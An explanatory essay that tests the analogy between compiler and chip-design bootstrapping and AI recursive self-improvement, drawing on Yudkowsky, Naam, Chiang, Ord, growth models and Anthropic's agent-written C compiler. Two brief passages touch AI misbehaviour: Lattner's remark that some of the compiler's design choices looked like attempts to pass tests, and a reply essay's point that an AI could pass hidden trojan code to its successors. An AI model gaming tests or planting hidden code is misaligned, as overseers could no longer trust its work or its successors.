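# Where compiler and chip-design bootstrapping breaks down as an analogy for AI self-improvement

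## The comparison and how to test it

In computing, bootstrapping means using a technology to build the next version of the same technology. The standard examples are compilers and chip-design software. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Chip-design software, known in the industry as electronic design automation (EDA), simulates circuits, lays them out and checks them before they are manufactured. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long expected a similar process in AI, with far larger consequences. They call it recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement adds to the ability to make the next.

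The expectation goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Authors disagree about how much a loop must do to deserve the name. The software developer Willison (2026) applies it whenever "AI systems help train their successors". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses the term broadly, covering everything from loops in which people still do almost all the work to loops in which AI does everything, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to spread the idea, reserves the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with.

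Programmers often write a new version of a compiler in the language that the compiler translates, then use the old version to translate it. If the new version produces faster code, they can run it on its own source code to get a compiler that does the same translations in less time. Repeating this step with the faster compiler produces the same program, because the source code and the translation rules haven't changed, so the next gain requires someone to think of a better rule.

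The chip-design loop is longer and passes through a factory. Engineers describe in a specialized language what a circuit should do. Design software turns the description into a network of logic gates, decides where to put the gates and wires, and simulates the result to catch errors. Nobody could do this by hand for a chip with billions of transistors. The finished chips go into the computers used to design the next chip, and faster computers allow more thorough simulation.

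### The comparison and the reply to it

People who doubt that AI self-improvement will run away often point to compilers and chip design. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes a 2010 essay in which the software engineer Ramez Naam called Intel a self-improving superintelligence whose growth was nonetheless slowing. Naam took this to show that self-improvement is ordinary and tame, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has since drawn a similar lesson from compilers. But skeptics are not the only people who use the comparison. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, argued that computers already help to design the next generation of computers and do more of the work each time, so the self-improvement Yudkowsky placed in the future had been under way for decades. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, attributed to Tyler the claim that Moore's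 law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was "already recursive". Tyler disowned the wording but accepted the position, saying that the developments of each generation "cumulatively accelerate the rate of progress that leads to the next". Like Naam, Tyler saw self-improvement as ordinary, but expected it to go further and to speed up once people dropped out of the loop.

In a reply posted on December 1, 2008, Yudkowsky had argued that people invented farming, science, professional specialization and better tools with much the same brains as the first farmers. Progress to date, in his account, came from a constant brain using a growing stock of knowledge, whereas an AI that improved its own way of thinking could use those gains to improve its thinking further. The idea was already a few years old. *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a 2006 mailing-list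 exchange, uses the term "weakly self-improving processes" for the older pattern, in which something constant (evolution, or the human brain) works on a growing pool of genes or knowledge.

Here, "the designer" means whoever or whatever decides what to try next and works out how to do it, as opposed to the tools used. The reply makes three claims. The first is a description: the old loops improved the tools but left the designer unchanged. The second is an explanation, that the loops did not accelerate because the designer stayed the same. The third is a forecast that AI will remove this obstacle. A reader can accept the description without accepting the explanation or the forecast.

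The description is close to true if the designer is only a brain. Tyler objected that people do not think with their brains alone. Someone who could photograph an IQ test and send it to hired solvers would get an extremely high score with the same brain. Naam likewise counted Intel's teams and their computers together as one intelligence. These examples show that tools raise what people achieve, which Yudkowsky never denied. They are weaker evidence that a faster chip makes an engineer better at deciding what to try. Still, an engineer who can simulate a hundred layouts in an afternoon will consider ideas that an engineer with time for one would not, so designer and tool are less distinct than they would have to be for the reply to fully succeed.

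The explanation is the weakest part. At least three other factors could have limited compiler and chip-design bootstrapping, and each could do so no matter how good the designer was.

One is that the problems got harder. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70 percent of 2). But this calculation assumes that the team could build something twice as intelligent as itself, and doesn't give the AI the same advantage. With that advantage, the AI could design a successor 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. The next three generations would reach 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, so the gains would shrink even though each designer was more intelligent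 than the last, and the series would level off at 4.

Steps that nobody improved may also have limited the overall speed. Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. Or there may have been little left to gain, which is the obvious explanation when a compiler has already translated itself with its own best rules.

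It is also somewhat unclear what needs explaining. "Stalled" describes self-compilation, which gives one boost and then nothing, but not chips, which improved exponentially for decades. Exponential growth means the same percentage gain every year, and chips supposedly never raised that percentage. Whether that is true depends on the measure. *122 years of moores law tesla ai update* (2021), a blog post that tracks how much computing power $1,000 buys, reports that the amount doubled every two years over the long run and every year for the last 35. If so, chips did speed up. One shift to a faster exponential is far from runaway growth, but it contradicts the claim that chips never accelerated.

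Much of the steady gain had a physical source. According to Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip*, for 30 years smaller transistors also needed less voltage and current to switch, a pattern called Dennard scaling. The pattern ended when features shrank below 65 nanometers and the transistors began to leak electrons. The engineers had the same kind of brain before and after this change, so their brains cannot explain it.

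The forecast's early record was poor. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that every attempt over half a century to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed, and that the idea had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Those programs had almost no research ability to feed back. AI has since taken over parts of the designer's job. Ord's examples include finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. Even so, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thinks that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that one remains credible.

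### Measuring a loop

In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a circle without any acceleration, so the existence of a loop shows little. The quantity to look for is feedback strength, meaning how much the rate of improvement rises when the technology gets better. Yudkowsky proposes a perturbation test in which we raise the loop's output from outside, leave everything else alone, and see whether the rate of improvement rises.

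In the illustration, a friend earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays a $500 coupon each year, and spends the coupon too. Cumulative earnings after *t* years rise from 100,000*t* dollars to 100,500*t*, an extra $5,000 on a million over ten years. Earnings still grow linearly, at a slightly higher rate. By contrast, an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests four-fifths of the coupons increases the holding by 4 percent of its current value each year. It reaches about $148,000 after ten years and $711,000 after fifty.

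If the friend receives an unexpected $10,000 and spends it, next year's income is the same as it would have been. Someone who habitually invests half of any windfall would earn another $250 a year from then on at the same interest rate, and more as the interest is reinvested. The test's result is a matter of degree, because Yudkowsky also allows for a person who invests 0.1% of everything they earn. That is a real loop and it never stops, but it is so weak that any stronger one would outpace it.

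Yudkowsky classes the self-optimizing compiler with the single bond because it speeds itself up once and the extra speed leads to no further improvement. A chip company is harder to classify, and a former Intel engineer disputed Yudkowsky's answer under the same post. Testing it would mean giving a company computers ten years more advanced while keeping everything else the same, which hardly anyone can do. People mostly run the test as a thought experiment instead, so the result is limited by how well they know the work.

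Growth models put the same idea into an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r is the feedback strength, so doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r.

At r = 0, a better technology improves no faster than a worse one, and growth is linear, as it is for the friend with the single bond. Between 0 and 1, a better technology improves faster, but its speed rises less than proportionally with its level, A. With r = 1/2, doubling A raises the speed by only 41 percent, so a technology that was improving by 10 percent a year now improves by about 7 percent. At r = 1, speed rises in proportion to A, and growth is exponential. Above 1, the yearly percentage increases as A grows, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. With r = 2 and a starting rate of 10 percent a year, A doubles after five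 years, reaches ten times its starting level after nine, and is infinite after ten. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; something outside the model takes over first.

An exponential curve alone does not show that r equals 1. Ord notes that Moore's law has needed ever more labor and capital to continue. If the number of engineers grows fast enough, chips can improve exponentially even though better chips do little to help design the next ones. The perturbation test distinguishes this case from one where r equals 1, because it changes the chips and keeps the number of engineers the same.

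A model that Ord takes over from the economics of growth brings the engineers in explicitly:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises. As long as people do the research and their number stays constant, the exponent on A is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research instead, labor becomes computing power, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A, so L = CA. With computing power constant, the exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β.

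This is the exact form of the reply to the comparison, and the reply is half right. Once the technology supplies the research labor, r rises by λ, which no compiler or chip ever achieved by itself. But growth becomes faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the loop accelerates. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that β is 1, then r is 0.7 and progress slows in percentage terms, although the designer still improves at every turn. Ord adds that A stands for efficiency in this model, so the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labor and leaves out any gain in its intelligence. The real loop could therefore be stronger.

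AI can also speed up research without any feedback. If it made progress ten times faster and then never improved further, each year would hold a decade of work and the curve would keep its shape. Ord thinks this alone could be dangerous.

How big a one-off speed-up can get depends on the steps it does not reach. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

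1/((1−p) + p/s)

Speeding up 80 hours of a 100-hour project eightfold cuts those hours to 10, so the whole project takes 30 hours and goes 3.3 times faster. The 20 hours of slow steps, originally a fifth of the project, are now two-thirds of it. Even if the other steps took no time at all, those 20 hours would limit the overall speed-up to 5 times. But Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. In practice, people do more of whatever has become faster and find ways to rely less on the slow steps, so a limit calculated for the old way of working may be too low for the new one.

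### Four questions to ask of any loop

The loop in an AI system may improve the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it can do. Or it may improve the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The difference matters for the reply because a better scaffold around the same model can amount to little more than a better tool. Ord expects that an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold without changing the model would make some gains and then run out of them.

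The comparison should identify the work that the improved tool does not speed up, which corresponds to the 20 hours in the Amdahl example. In AI research, one candidate is research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Another is R&D compute, the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Even if an AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute, it still has to wait for machines to run it on.

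Every loop needs an evaluator, meaning the test, metric or person that determines whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator is fixed if the loop does not improve it. For a compiler that translates itself, the test is simply whether the new program does the same translations in less time. Other loops need much more verification (checking that a design, program or result is correct), which can use up the time saved by faster design. Ord observes that much recent progress in AI has relied on training with answers a program can check, and that performance may plateau where no such check exists.

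A loop's generation time, the length of one turn, is the time between one version and the next version that it helped to build. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest lags in software, where a turn means training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it means building new factories. Ord's range runs from seconds for a new scaffold, through months for a better way of training a model, to decades for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips. If turns have a minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity by a given date, because only a finite number of turns fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The example with r = 2 reached infinity in ten years on the assumption that every gain fed back immediately. If the gains instead feed back once a year, with the same starting rate, A is about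 six times its starting level after ten years.

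## A compiler that compiles itself and a compiler written by AI

Suppose a team has an old compiler, C1, that produces slow programs. The team writes the source code for a better compiler with new optimizations, which are rules for replacing part of a program with something equivalent that runs faster. C1 compiles this source code into C2. C2 applies the optimizations to everything it compiles, but it runs slowly because C1 compiled it without them. C2 then compiles the same source code into C3, which applies the same optimizations and also runs faster because C2 applied them to it. If the optimizations halve a typical program's running time and C2 takes an hour to compile the source code, C3 takes half an hour.

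C2 and C3 both perform the translation f that the source code S describes, so compiling S with either one produces the same program, f(S). C3 and every later compiler are therefore identical.

Compiler developers rely on this. GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux, bootstraps in three stages that correspond to C2, C3 and C4. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual, describes a comparison of the last two stages, which should produce the same object files (the compiled pieces of a program). If the files differ, something is wrong with the compiler. GCC's developers recommend bootstrapping in the installation guide because it tests the compiler more completely. About performance, they say only that the resulting compiler "could also have better performance".

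### What the loop leaves fixed

The compiler's list of optimizations stays as the team wrote it. In *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter described a modern compiler as a big collection of separate tools that each make one kind of change to the code. People choose the tools and order them to give good results on a wide range of programs. Producing faster code requires running more of these tools and waiting longer for the compiler to finish, and the commenter noted that many known tricks are too slow for everyday use.

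The meaning of the program is also fixed. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), an optimizing compiler may only produce code that does the same thing faster. It has no representation of the program's purpose, so it cannot replace the program with a more useful one. This restriction makes it fairly safe to let a compiler work on itself. *Safe recursive self-improvement with verified compilers* proposes such compilers as a test case for self-improving AI because compiler safety has clear formal definitions. Finally, C3 runs on the same processor as C2, and rearranging instructions cannot make the processor faster.

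Yudkowsky considered one exception, a compiler that searches for optimizations until it runs out of time. A faster version would search further in the same time, so C4 would differ from C3. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the next version searches 20 percent more and ends up 24 percent faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8 percent faster. Each additional gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total levels off at 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25 percent. If the first pass made the compiler 50 percent faster, the total would level off at 100 percent, and if it made the compiler 100 percent faster, the total would never level off. Yudkowsky called it unrealistic to assume that gains are proportional to searching. A sensible search tries the most promising optimizations first, so a real compiler would probably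 gain less.

A compiler can also get new information from outside. A commenter under the same post mentioned profile-guided optimization, which records how a program runs and uses the record to choose optimizations. The commenter called the speedups in Microsoft's compilers worthwhile but modest.

### Chiang's argument and a reply

Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* appeared in The New Yorker on March 31, 2021. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, it examines the concern that AI programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end. Bootstrapped compilers are one of Chiang's examples. He also imagines taking an AI program as capable as an average programmer and running it a hundred times faster for a year, which he compares to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with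 one programming task. Similarly, C3 is faster than C2 but has no optimization that C2 lacked. Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but at the level of human civilization as a whole. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to the essay, mostly agrees with this.

Yudkowsky had made the same point about compilers 13 years before Chiang, writing that a compiler's improvements to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself". He therefore compared using a compiler to improve itself to buying a single bond. The two disagree about whether AI will behave like a compiler.

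Another reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, calls bootstrapping "quite a good analogy" but uses it to make a point about security. A compiler can contain hidden code that it copies into every compiler it builds, even when the source code is clean. Programmers call this a Thompson-style trojan, after the computer scientist Ken Thompson. It works because nobody can realistically work out everything a large piece of machine code will do. This is a reason to worry about what an AI might pass on to its successors, but it has little bearing on how fast they would improve.

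The reply is more mixed on speed. Chiang doubts that someone with an IQ of 300 could figure out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. The reply is that 301 may be easier to imagine, and that this step could be repeated fifty times. But Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler also improves at every step, and it never gains more than 25 percent. Fifty small steps add up to 50 points only if the steps don't shrink, which is what Chiang doubts.

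The reply's argument about computing power is stronger. Chiang is skeptical that minds have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how the mind works. According to the reply, AI has such a knob, because developers can add computing power without understanding the networks that result. The compiler is a poor comparison here because it gives the same output on a faster machine, only sooner, whereas a model trained with more computing power can often do things that one trained with less can't. But someone still has to supply that computing power, so the AI improves itself this way only if its own work pays for more of it or makes better use of it.

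### Whether compilers improved the programmer

Besides becoming faster, a compiler can improve by accepting a better language, and this second gain does help the people who write the compiler. *Compiler Quest*, a tutorial, compares bootstrapping to a role-playing game. The player starts with a primitive compiler whose only merit is being able to build itself. Its language is so unpleasant that the player can bear to write only a few improvements. Once compiled, these make the next improvements easier to write, and the cycle repeats many times.

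It is harder to say whether this improves the designer or only saves work. A trusted compiler seems to save engineers work by making decisions for them, and most have little idea how it makes those decisions. Snyder (2026), in *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, gives the example of choosing which values to keep in registers, the small, fast storage inside a processor. Lattner (2026), who built the compiler Clang, recalls in *The Claude C Compiler* that early programmers wrote assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions, by hand. Once compilers became reliable, programmers became "vastly more ambitious", and entire industries emerged. Neither Snyder nor Lattner quantifies the effect.

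In the comments under *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how much of an advantage computers give people. Yudkowsky had suggested about 10 percent. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern tools make an office worker only 10 percent more productive than 1950s tools would, and asked, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that the only productivity that counts is the part that goes into making better tools, which then make still better ones. Yudkowsky conceded that programming languages help people write better programming languages, but said computer science would probably not be far behind where it is today if nobody had invented the mouse. Another commenter said that editors help to build better editors "but not by much", because a significantly better editor requires better concepts.

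The mouse is a convenient example for Yudkowsky's side, but high-level languages fit his case less well, because hardly anyone would attempt to write a modern optimizing compiler in assembly language. Without earlier compilers, many later optimizations would have come much later or not at all. Still, Lattner's account of the history supports the commenter. In that account, progress in compilers came from conceptual leaps, such as new intermediate representations (the forms a program takes between source code and machine code), and from getting groups of people to work together.

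Compilers therefore had some effect on the designer. They took over part of working out how to do things, and they made larger projects practical, which changed what people tried. They helped much less with thinking of the next optimization. In the growth equation, feedback through speed alone is 0, but feedback through the language is above 0. The feedback through the language was evidently never strong enough to make people unnecessary, since they wrote every new rule.

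### Claude's C compiler

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* by its researcher Nicholas Carlini. The article describes how 16 agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that could run commands and edit files, worked for two weeks on one codebase to write a compiler. Each agent had its own copy of the code in a container, an isolated environment. It claimed a task by writing a small text file, so that no other agent would start on it, then merged its changes into the shared version. When it finished, a script started a new session with no memory of the last. No agent was in charge. Most picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, while a few had standing jobs such as removing duplicate code or making the compiled programs faster.

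Carlini specified some of the design, including the general kind of intermediate representation, and left the details to Claude. The agents had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's.

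Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Carlini found good existing test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs and added new tests as Claude's mistakes revealed gaps. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from merging such changes.

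A calculation in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) helps explain why the tests mattered so much. The compiler has 351 files. If each had a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be 0.90^351, or about 10^−14 percent. An 11-file portion would be correct about 31 percent of the time, so 13 attempts would give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct version. This is only a rough guide because it treats errors as independent and ignores repairs. The extra attempts would also be of almost no use without a test to identify a correct version.

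The kernel was harder because it is one huge program that either works or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the bug's location. Each agent could then look for a different bug.

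C was therefore an unusually favorable choice. People had already settled what a C program should do, written thousands of tests and built a compiler that gives the right answer for almost any input. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of Claude's compiler, notes that GCC is the result of nearly 40 years of work by thousands of contributors. The $20,000 covers none of this earlier work. Claude's work also didn't improve GCC or the existing test suites, so these parts of the evaluator stayed fixed, while Carlini improved the rest by hand.

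### What the tests missed

Carlini reports that programs compiled with Claude's C Compiler run more slowly than those compiled with GCC with all optimizations turned off. Other measurements vary widely. In *CCC vs GCC*, the database SQLite gave correct results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a benchmark that unoptimized GCC code finished in 10.3 seconds, or 737 times as long. A single query took nearly all of that time; inserting 100,000 rows took only 1.7 times as long as with GCC. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, found an average performance loss of more than 70 percent across eight standard benchmark programs. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a smaller program and found the code 12 percent faster than unoptimized GCC's but 2.76 times slower than optimized GCC's.

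In *CCC vs GCC*, an independent test, Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the build then failed with 40,784 errors when the compiled files were linked together. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's linker and its assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code. The independent test used GCC only for the early boot code and the files already in assembly language, which may explain the different result. Claude's compiler needs GCC for the boot code on x86 processors because its own version is more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32.

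The tests were unlikely to catch some of the compiler's faults. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that the compiler handles correct C well but is very poor at detecting invalid C, and that at least one optimization does nothing even though code for it exists. A test that checks only whether a valid program gives the right answer would miss both problems. Lattner also thought several design choices looked like attempts to pass tests, where a person would have built something more general.

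Lattner was impressed that an AI could keep such a large system coherent, but saw "nothing novel" in it. The result resembled a good textbook compiler, with an architecture much like that of LLVM, the widely used compiler framework that includes Clang. Lattner links this to the tests used to judge the work: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist". The tests can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can time a compiled program and check whether it runs faster than GCC's version. Carlini even assigned one agent to work on producing efficient code. The limit on speed was apparently the agents' ability. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the weaknesses, mostly without success, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

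### Later compilers and where the gains went

Those limits changed quickly. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a C compiler that agents running the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote from scratch in 123.4 hours. It has 219,676 lines of Rust, about twice as many as Claude's, and using the model cost $44.38, about 1/450 as much as for Claude's compiler. The two projects aren't equivalent, since the newer compiler targets only x86 processors and its tests included SQLite but not the Linux kernel.

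Tests and a reference compiler were again essential. One check used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and compared the new compiler's results with Clang's. At first, 61 of 100 programs passed. Repairs raised the number to 93, and the other seven ran out of time under both compilers. All 93 still passed after a later revision.

An AI-written JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs code in web pages, has also outscored an established one on a fixed test. In *js262 faceoff*, several models wrote such engines. Claude Opus 4.8's engine scored 88.9 percent on the test suite when the model used the standard scaffold. With a scaffold that ran parallel workflows at maximum effort, its engine scored 92.8 percent, higher than the mature engine QuickJS-NG. GPT-5.5's engine compiled six additional programs without reporting an error but ran all six incorrectly.

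None of these products made its designer better. Carlini had used the compiler project as a benchmark for a series of Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, but it could not compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. That improvement came from Anthropic training a new model, before the compiler existed. Yudkowsky's perturbation test implies that the compiler would not improve Claude in the future either. If someone handed Anthropic a version that was ten times better, the next Claude session would still start with the same weights. Anthropic could benefit indirectly, because Carlini learned how to write tests for agents and now has a harder benchmark for the next model, but both gains depend on people to apply them.

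Huang and colleagues' setup comes closer to a loop, because each agent inherits the code, tests and notes that earlier agents left. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash took over a compiler started by another model, GLM 5.2, and continued the work using only the files. The gains accumulated in the project, and the models were interchangeable. This is much like Yudkowsky's picture of human history, in which a constant brain draws on a growing stock of knowledge, but with an AI in place of the brain.

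Replacing the human designer with an AI therefore changes how the loop behaves only if some of the resulting improvements help develop the AI that does the designing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up code used to train the models it runs on. A better C compiler could in principle help in the same way, but only if it improved on the compilers that AI developers already use.

*Jasper rough cut* (Lavena, 2026) describes AI agents building a compiler for a new language, Jasper, with the aim of eventually writing the compiler in Jasper itself. In September 2026 the work cost $1,398 and took about two hours of Lavena's time a day, and a new build option cut the running time of Jasper programs by 45 percent. Once the compiler can compile itself, such improvements will make it faster too. Jasper may be more convenient for the agents to work in, as earlier languages were for human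 programmers, but using it will not change the models behind the agents.

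## Intel's engineers and the computers they design

Chips are a harder case than compilers because they kept improving for decades. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam describes Intel as tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores, all working to design better processors and better software for designing them. Naam credits this loop with helping to drive Moore's law but sees no sign of runaway growth, because each doubling took roughly the same time.

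In the 2010 essay that Vinding quotes, Naam added that Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms than before, and that the same was true of Intel and most large technology companies. This is weaker evidence, because a company's sales growth can slow as it runs out of new customers, even while its products improve as fast as ever.

Naam also argues that the first AI more intelligent than a person would still be far less intelligent than the combined group of people who made it possible, including those who developed the metallurgy and printing techniques behind its chips. The novelist Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replies that this AI would not be the only one for long, because anyone with enough computers can copy a program, whereas Intel can't copy its best engineer. Hertling guesses that there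 are hundreds or low thousands of very strong human chess players, while millions of computers can run the best chess software. If an AI needed 10,000 computers at first and computing power doubled every 18 months, it would need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty.

### Giving the engineers different computers

Naam assumes that Intel's computers did a lot to speed up its engineers. Yudkowsky doubted this, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he applied the perturbation test to Intel in two ways. In the first, Intel's engineers in 2008 can use only computers from 1998. In the second, they get computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody can learn from the hardware. Yudkowsky expected little effect in either case, with a doubling taking perhaps 19 months with the old machines and 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. Intel probably spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories,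 so a lack of computing power was unlikely to be holding back its research.

Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing power by about 100. If the pace of progress is proportional to the engineers' computing power raised to some exponent, Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months per doubling implies an exponent of about 0.01. With an exponent of 1, the sealed computers would cut the time per doubling from 18 months to less than six days.

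One commenter called the guess "simple to disprove", arguing that a machine from 1998 could not simulate a research chip from 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would simply link many old machines together, and that the cost would still be small for the company. Someone else thought the hard part was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, and that a company that managed this could reuse its old design. In *COMP: Moore's Law*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, one participant knew of several chips that were months late because the design tools and processes couldn't handle their complexity.

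A former Intel employee, who had spent two years in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes, then gave a better-informed answer. The former employee said that more computing power did lead to faster progress, probably almost linearly, and that "the multiplier is not small". For example, engineers use realistic simulations of a chip's physics to find its critical paths, the slowest routes that signals take through the chip, which limit its speed. Better simulations let engineers leave smaller safety margins. Critical paths also change unpredictably when circuits shrink, which makes reusing an old design harder than it sounds.

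In the other example, a colleague worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope and wrote much of the software to coordinate the two. The tool revealed the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. The former employee also doubted that Intel could replace fast processors with many slow ones, because few people could write software that divided the work efficiently.

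Yudkowsky, who had not realized how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations, asked for an estimate. The former employee answered that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. The estimate assumed no speed-up in developing the manufacturing process, because that requires a lot of physical experimentation. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Intel would have little reason to rush out hundreds of similar designs and would more likely use the extra computing power to try much stranger ones.

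On that assumption, both of them could be right. Moore's law is about the number of transistors, which would keep growing on schedule, as Yudkowsky guessed, while engineers got far more out of each transistor. In an intermediate case, if every 18-month generation consisted of nine months of design followed by nine months of manufacturing work, making design 100 times faster would shorten the generation to 9.1 months, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. Nobody in the discussion knew the real proportions of design and manufacturing time.

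Individual processors had almost stopped getting faster by 2008, and Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would slow down if Intel's work depended on their speed. The former employee expected Intel to cope, because programmers had learned to spread well-structured simulations over dozens or even hundreds of processors. Transistor counts kept rising for years, so progress didn't depend on the speed of a single processor, but it may still have depended on total computing power.

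Tyler thought that changing only Intel's computers was "the wrong sum". Intel's chips had minor direct effects inside the company, but they also helped the people who wrote its design software and made its screens and keyboards. Giving everyone old computers would be a fairer test, and would surely slow progress more, but it would still measure how much people benefit from better tools.

If the feedback was weak, something else must explain the steady doubling. Yudkowsky suggested that the market may respond to computing power logarithmically, so each doubling is worth about the same to buyers. Intel would then spend whatever it took to deliver the next doubling, but no more. The former employee said that design cycles stayed about the same length because designing increasingly complex chips used up the extra computing power. Either explanation could be true even if the engineers had been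 getting more intelligent.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were uploads, meaning simulations of human brains, running on the chips they design. Faster chips would make the engineers think faster.

Let s be the speed of the chips compared with their speed at the start. With ordinary engineers, Moore's law is s = 2^(t/18), where t is calendar time in months. Their brains run at a constant speed, so the historical record can't show whether progress depends on the calendar or on how long the engineers have spent thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky considers the second more plausible. If y is the time that the engineers experience, known as subjective time, then s = 2^(y/18). Uploads that run s times as fast as a person experience s months in each calendar month, so

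dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The first doubling takes 18 months. The uploads now think twice as fast, so their next 18 subjective months take nine calendar months, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18/(1 − 1/2) = 36 months

This sum applies if the uploads move to faster chips only after each complete doubling. If every small improvement takes effect immediately, as in the equation, the speed becomes infinite after 18/ln 2 months, or about 26 months. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a similar model in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years and the whole series takes four.

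The perturbation test now gives a very different result. If the uploads receive chips from six doublings ahead, progress becomes 64 times faster, although they know no more than before. If they reached a dead end that would take ordinary engineers ten years to get past, uploads running at 64 times human speed would need about eight weeks. As Yudkowsky put it, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." This supports the reply to the comparison, because the same chips have a much larger effect when they run the engineers than when the engineers only use them.

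Yudkowsky states the many assumptions this result depends on. Everyone else must run on the chips too, so that customers and investors keep pace with the engineers. Robotic hands and senses must speed up as much as the engineers' thinking, and so must factory work. Chip technology must not have reached its physical limits, and the simulated brains must be able to make full use of each faster chip. Suppose all of this holds except that six of the original 18 months are physical factory work that never gets faster. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, gradually approaching six, and ten of them take 84 months.

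Yudkowsky did not consider the scenario realistic, and thought it left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion because the engineers get faster but not smarter. Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than speed, so a chimpanzee given 100 years still can't do what a human does in 95.

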